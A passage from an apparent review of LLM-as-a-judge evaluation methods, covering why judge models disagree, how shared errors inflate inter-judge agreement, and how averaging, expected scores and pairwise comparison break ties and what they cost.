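When Gulaya added two Gemini judges, alpha fell to 0.535 and the lowest rho between any two judges fell to 0.29. Gulaya attributes the fall in alpha to severity, since the Gemini judges scored about one point higher than the others. Severity can't be the whole explanation, because a constant shift in scores leaves rank correlations unchanged. Gulaya also notes that the Gemini judges had scored only some of the responses, which may have contributed. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct answers with generic padding an average of only 1.20, while the three Claude judges gave them 5.00. The Gemini judges were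 probably applying different standards as well as being more lenient.

Dalerci and colleagues found a case where differences in severity explain little of the disagreement between judges. GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored 200 outputs on measures such as faithfulness to the source. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 across the measures, and the average rho was almost the same, from 0.43 to 0.68. If the judges had differed mainly in severity, rho would have been much higher than alpha.

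Random variation between runs wasn't the cause either, because the scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. When Dalerci and colleagues read the outputs with the largest disagreements, they found the judges used different criteria. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. A more precise rubric might fix a disagreement like that, but subtracting a constant from a judge's scores won't.

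### Which people the judge agrees with

Evaluators often report a judge's correlation with human ratings as if it would be the same for any competent group of raters. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) tested this assumption on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, scored the same summaries.

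The table shows ordinary correlations with the average score of each group. The last column compares each crowdworker with the average of the other four.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
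| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks moderately good when compared with the experts and almost worthless when compared with the crowdworkers. A weak judge can't explain this gap, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. From the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

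The crowdworkers weren't answering at random either, since they agreed well with each other. Both groups' averages were reliable by the usual measures. But reliability measures only whether the members of a group agree, and they can agree about something other than what the evaluator wants to know.

Narayanan also split the variance in each group's scores by source. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance alone would produce with 16 systems. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores, though chance alone would produce about 6% with 100 articles. Most of the agreement among crowdworkers remains unexplained.

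The crowdworkers' scores are therefore a poor reference for comparing summarization systems, however reliable they are. This doesn't prove the experts were right. The experts scored in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which probably brought their scores closer together. The crowdworkers scored only once, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the procedure. A report on a judge should say who supplied the reference scores, how they did so, and whether those scores distinguish the systems at all.

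### How shared errors raise agreement

When there are no human scores, evaluators sometimes treat agreement between several judges as evidence that the judges are right. This works only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's score is

score = quality + shared error + own error

and the three parts are independent. The shared error is the same for every judge, for example because they all like long responses. If Q, S and E are the variances of the three parts, then

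correlation between two judges = (Q + S) / (Q + S + E)

correlation of one judge with quality = √(Q / (Q + S + E))

The shared error counts as agreement in the first formula and as error in the second. In both cases in the table, quality makes up half the variance of each judge's scores.

| | No shared error | Mostly shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Q, S and E | 50%, 0%, 50% | 50%, 35%, 15% |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.50 | 0.85 |
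| Correlation of one judge with quality | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of five judges' average with quality | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The individual judges are equally accurate in both cases, but those that share errors agree with each other much more. Averaging their scores also improves accuracy much less, because it removes only the errors that differ between judges. An evaluator who picks a panel for its high agreement may therefore end up with judges that add little information beyond what one of them provides.

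In this model, two judges can have a correlation of 0.90 with each other either because each has a correlation of 0.95 with quality and they share no errors, or because they share only errors and neither correlates with quality at all. Gulaya's judges had correlations of about 0.90, and no person checked their scores. Gulaya therefore claims only that the judges agree on the direction of a change, and says that human annotation would be needed to show which responses are right.

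The judges in that study may have shared the error of favoring longer responses. When the predicting model had no information about the author, longer responses scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation nearly disappeared when the model had that information. Gulaya suggests that the judges may have mistaken padding for effort. Another possible explanation is that short responses were more often outright refusals, which deserved low scores.

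A judge's agreement with itself is the extreme case, because repeated runs share all of the judge's consistent errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B scored 300 responses from 0 to 100 and gave 97.3% of them the same score on all three runs, but its ordinary correlation with the average human score was only 0.28. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.34. Noise in the human scores can't explain such low correlations, because the nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other.

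### Steady judges can miss what matters

Judges can share an error by failing to notice the same thing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited claims in two ways. Irrelevant edits changed only the format, tone or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Relevant edits made the claim stronger or broader, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three people checked the edits without knowing each edit's purpose, and 246 of the 288 relevant edits and 96 of the 190 irrelevant ones passed.

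The seven judges graded the claims, and Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff for each judge. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after 31.9% of relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, changing its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits. Llama 4 Scout, one of the two steadiest judges, changed its verdict after 9.3%.

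These figures partly reflect the choice of cutoffs. Chen and colleagues chose cutoffs at which every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of irrelevant edits. A less strict requirement would have allowed more verdict changes on both relevant and irrelevant edits. Like any coarse scale, the cutoffs also hide changes in a judge's assessment that are too small to change its verdict. Judges may therefore detect more than 32% of relevant changes, but the results still show that a steady judge can be insensitive to what it is supposed to measure.

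If two judges each reacted to 32% of the relevant edits independently, they would both miss 46% of them and so agree while both being wrong. The study doesn't report how often judges missed the same edits, but all seven changed their verdict less often after edits that made a claim more forceful (26% on average) than after edits that made it broader (38%), although the difference was tiny for Llama 4 Scout. If these judges were used as a panel, they would probably miss many of the same overconfident claims.

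Judges can also share errors with the reference scores. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length and punctuation, then tested them on four public sets of paired responses. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best on human votes from MT-Bench. The study doesn't show whether people favor certain surface features or better responses tend to have them. Either way, a judge could match more than half of these labels without understanding the responses.

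Using judges from different companies may reduce shared errors but doesn't rule them out, because the judges may have been trained on similar text or given the same faulty input. In Cochran's study of research questions, for example, the script that shortened the cited passages would have misled any judge that relied on them. Edits with a known effect are a more direct test, because they show whether the judges' scores change when they should.

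Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement, because two judges that order the same responses very differently can't both be accurate. If two judges each correlate with true quality at a, they must correlate with each other at 2a² − 1 or higher. Two judges that correlate at 0.43, the lowest average in Dalerci and colleagues' study, therefore can't both correlate with quality above 0.85.

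## Ways to recover distinctions that a coarse scale hides

Two responses can both get a 4 even if the judge nearly gave one a 5 and the other a 3. An evaluator can try to recover this difference by averaging repeated scores from one judge, averaging scores from several judges, using the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, or asking the judge to compare the responses directly.

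### Averaging repeated scores

The average of several scores can fall between two levels of the scale, but only if the scores vary. In the rounding model with five levels from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, responses with qualities of 0.55 and 0.60 both usually get 0.5. But the first gets 0.75 about 11% of the time and the second about 34%, so their long-run averages are about 0.53 and 0.58. Without noise, both would get 0.5 every time, and averaging wouldn't separate them.

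Averaging worked well in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), which used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 1, and its judgment counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than all three others. Lail and Markham also tried adding to the judge's prompt a sentence on what mattered for that type of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics.

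| Method | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1 |
| One score, with the added sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | about 1 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Average of eight, with the added sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Eight scores requested together cost only five times as much as one, because the evaluator pays for the prompt once. Most of the gain came from the first three scores. Smaller models gained more, and eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% for 1.2 times the cost of one score from the full model.

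Much of the 9.8-point gain depends on counting every tie as wrong. Breaking ties at random would reduce the gain to about 2 points if each tie were between the correct response and one other (81.9% accuracy with one score and 83.8% with eight), or to about 6 points if all four responses tied each time.

Landesberg also found that averaging removed many more ties than errors. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another version scored each response once and rescored only the top two when they were close. In a simulation on the same data, it reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) develops the same idea more formally, allocating repeats according to how much the scores vary. It notes that one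 score may be enough for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?", while an answer about effective leadership may need many.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026), a study at the education nonprofit Khan Academy, found that repeated calls to a judge did not help. The judges read 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematics answers, and decided which of two or three criteria each student had met. Frohn took a majority vote over up to seven calls to the same judge, again at a temperature of 1, and compared it with the majority verdict of three trained people.

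| Judge | Agreement with itself over seven calls (kappa) | Agreement with people, one call (kappa) | Agreement with people, seven calls (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

The improvement from averaging repeated calls was not significant. A self-agreement of 0.942 means that two calls to GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts at most 3% of the time, so averaging had little variation to remove. The judges agreed with themselves much better than with people, so most of their errors must have recurred on every call.

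Both studies used GPT-5.4 at the same temperature and without extra reasoning, so the different results probably come from the tasks. Lail and Markham needed to separate four responses on a ten-level scale, where a small difference in average score can settle the order. Frohn's judges compared each answer with a fixed criterion, and a majority vote can only return yes or no. The share of yes votes could take values in between, but the calls were so consistent that it would be 0 or 1 for nearly every answer.

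For GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in Frohn's study, temperature mattered more than repeated calls. With one call, its agreement with people rose from 0.564 at temperature 0 to 0.750 at temperature 1. Agreement hardly changed for the full GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Averaging over different judges

Averaging scores from different judges can break ties that remain when one judge scores the responses repeatedly. In the example of ten responses, Judge A ties 8 of the 45 pairs and Judge B ties 6, but their average scores tie only 4. A and B each have a tie for first place, but their average ranks the first response alone at the top. Averaging A with C breaks no ties, because C's scores are always one level below A's. Averaging can also hide disagreement, as with the ninth response, which averages 3 even though neither A nor B gave it that score.

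How much a second judge adds depends on where the noise comes from. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured this with 1,200 chatbot responses to prompts designed to elicit flattery or agreement. Four judges scored each response three times from 1 to 5. The scale was effectively coarser than five points because the rubric described only levels 1, 3 and 5. When scoring sycophancy, no judge gave a 2 or a 4 more than 3.4% of the time.

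Differences between responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in scores, and the rest was noise. Of that noise, 46% came from variation in the same judge's repeated scores, and 54% came from the judges' differences in severity and their disagreements about particular responses. The 54% falls to 45% without one judge, whose individual scores had to be reconstructed from stored averages and standard deviations.

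If J is the judge-related share of the noise and R is the share from repeats, averaging r scores from each of m judges leaves

remaining noise = J/m + R/(m × r)

This gives the following shares of the noise in a single score:

| Scores averaged | All four judges in the estimate | Without the reconstructed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three from one judge | 69% | 63% |
| Any number from one judge | at least 54% | at least 45% |
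| One from each of three judges | 33% | 33% |

Splitting three calls among three judges removes about twice as much noise as sending all three to one judge. The advantage is smaller if the evaluator only needs to rank responses that the same judges have scored, because consistent differences in the judges' severity don't affect the order.

The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Keough's analysis can't test this, because an error that all four judges make looks like a real difference between responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared judges with people instead. Nine judges from seven model families classified sentence pairs, for example by whether one sentence followed from the other, and the reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors into an effective number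 of judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On the first dataset, k was 9 and ρ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The first five judges provided most of the benefit.

| Dataset | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
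| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison with the best judge is a strict test of panels, because an evaluator without reference labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges' accuracies on MNLI averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. The results also come from majority votes on classification tasks, and averaged scores for free text may behave somewhat differently.

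Using different models as judges reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges comparing pairs of responses were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. Errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Frohn describes a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues that found a similar pattern on short answers. Calling one model five times improved agreement with people by less than 1%. Combining five different models improved it more, but agreement was still modest.

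### Weighting the levels by their probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment before it writes one. When the next item is the score, the evaluator can read the probability of every level instead of keeping only the level that the judge writes. The expected score is

expected score = sum over levels of (level × probability of that level)

In this invented example, 4 is the most likely score for both responses:

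| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Second response | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

For the first response, the calculation is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.3. If the judge instead drew one score at random from these probabilities for each response, the two would tie 40% of the time. The averages of many draws would approach 4.3 and 3.7, but calculating those figures from the probabilities takes only a single call.

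The method takes little compute, but the evaluator needs access to the probabilities. Models with downloadable weights provide them, but some commercial services don't. The calculation also treats the levels as evenly spaced. A judge that splits its probability equally between 3 and 5 produces the same expected score as one that puts all of it on 4.

G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early source for this approach. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) write that Liu and colleagues noted the benefits of expected scores but didn't compare them with the most likely score. Wang and colleagues made that comparison with four judges, all now old models, on pairs of responses for which the preferred one was known. Across pointwise and pairwise judging, the expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

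The table shows two of the judges scoring RewardBench responses on a nine-level scale without first explaining their reasoning. Ties count as half correct.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy of the expected score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied by the most likely score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the expected score on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

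Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. If a new method changes only the tied pairs, then

gain in accuracy = share of pairs tied × (accuracy on those pairs − 50%)

For GPT-4o this is 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. For Llama it is 6.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.1.

Lengthening the scale did not help. When Wang and colleagues used 99 levels instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20%) and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Its expected scores were also less accurate on 99 levels (86.7%) than on nine (88.0%).

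An expected score depends on how the judge spreads probability across the levels, and asking the judge to reason before scoring can remove that spread. The reasoning usually follows one line of argument, so nearly all the probability then falls on one level. In tests by Wang and colleagues, reasoning first reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench from 10.3% to 3.9% of the range. Llama's expected scores were 79.3% accurate without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Across the scoring tests, expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The tests used only short explanations, so the result may not hold for newer models that reason at length.

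Girrbach and colleagues tested expected scores alongside two related methods. One prompts the judge to say whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The other trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge model's internal activations. The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of paired responses, with ties in the whole-number scores broken at random.

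| Judge | Whole numbers, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Expected scores improved three of the judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 much worse. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number or "yes" or "no", so its probabilities were useless. Probes worked for both Qwen3 and Prometheus, which suggests that the models contained information about quality that their output probabilities didn't reflect. But a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of better and worse responses to learn from.

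The benefit also depended on how the scores were used. When the judges ranked 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, Llama's correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ranking rose from 0.30 using whole numbers to 0.45 using expected scores. But Llama's average correlation with seven sets of individual ratings by people or GPT-4 was 0.61 using whole numbers and 0.60 using expected scores. The "yes" probability did worse on those sets, at 0.53, because most of its values were close to 0 or 1.

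### Comparing the responses directly

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still prefer one when it sees them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, using GPT-5 both to score each response on its own, from 0 to 100, and to compare the two directly. Direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. It also raised recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves, from 21.1% to 61.2%.

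According to the reference, one response was better in 3,662 of the pairs that the separate scores had tied. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy across the test ranged from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which raised recovery for both methods, but the comparison between them is fair because both were tested on the same pairs.

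Choosing among four responses gave mixed results. In one test, Landesberg scored four responses to each prompt and also compared all six possible pairs:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all comparisons | Tokens used by comparisons, relative to scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

Direct comparison cost more than twice as much as separate scoring and had lower recovery. With only four comparisons per prompt, recovery was 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, however, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%.

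Almost none of the prompts in the larger analysis had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats that analysis as exploratory. The smaller test had complete comparisons but only 40 prompts. Those prompts may not be typical, because GPT-5's separate scores did far better on them than in the main study, where recovery was 21.0%. There is good evidence that direct comparison helps with two responses, but whether it helps with four is unsettled.

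Position bias may have hurt the smaller test. Six calls for six pairs means that the judge saw each pair in only one order. Gondara and colleagues measured how much order can matter by running 500 comparisons in both orders with each of three judges. They recorded each verdict as a number from −2 to 2, positive when it favored the response shown first. If q is the judge's preference for a response and b is its bias toward the first position, then

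verdict when the response is first = q + b

verdict when the response is second = −q + b

The value b is half the sum of the two verdicts, and q is half their difference. The average b was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which favored the second position, and 0.89 for Nemotron, which favored the first. When the judges compared a response with an identical copy, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95.8% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3%.

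Position bias can largely decide which response wins. The tournament format always showed earlier-listed responses first. On prompts with four responses, Nemotron chose the first-listed one 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time. Each rate would be 25% if position didn't matter.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the position bias b, but four responses then take 12 comparisons instead of four separate scores. The remaining preference q can still be inaccurate. Nemotron's q had a correlation of only 0.10 with the difference in reference scores, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek's.

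If the judge's probabilities are available, the evaluator should average them across both presentation orders before picking a winner. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other. The two verdicts would cancel to a tie, but the average probability is 67.5% in favor of A. When Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between two responses or call a tie, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

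A judge's verdict may change between runs even when the setup is fixed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two systems on 500 prompts at a temperature of 0, then ran the same comparisons again. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Someone using the verdicts to choose individual responses may therefore need to repeat each comparison, as well as run it with the responses in both orders.

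### A finer score can still be wrong

All four methods produce fewer ties, but so would adding a random decimal to every score, so fewer ties alone don't show that a method has recovered real distinctions. In Landesberg, the five judges' scores were rescaled using response length as an extra input. This broke many ties, and recovery rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but among pairs that the scores separated, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Qwen3's whole-number scores had a correlation of 0.40 with GPT-5 Mini's ranking, while its expected scores, which could take almost any value between the levels, had a correlation of −0.15.

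Of these methods, only averaging over judges can remove an error that a judge makes every time, such as a preference for long responses, and only if the other judges don't share it. Direct comparison avoids differences in severity, but in Tripathi and colleagues' tests, features that didn't improve quality swayed judges more easily when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately.

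An evaluator can test a finer method on pairs of responses that tie on the coarse scale but not in a trusted reference. In Wang and colleagues' study, expected scores correctly ordered 72% of the pairs that GPT-4o had tied, and in Landesberg's study, direct comparisons correctly ordered 78.5% of tied pairs. In Girrbach and colleagues' comparison of scales, moving from five levels to ten broke some ties, but the new orderings were correct only slightly more often than chance.
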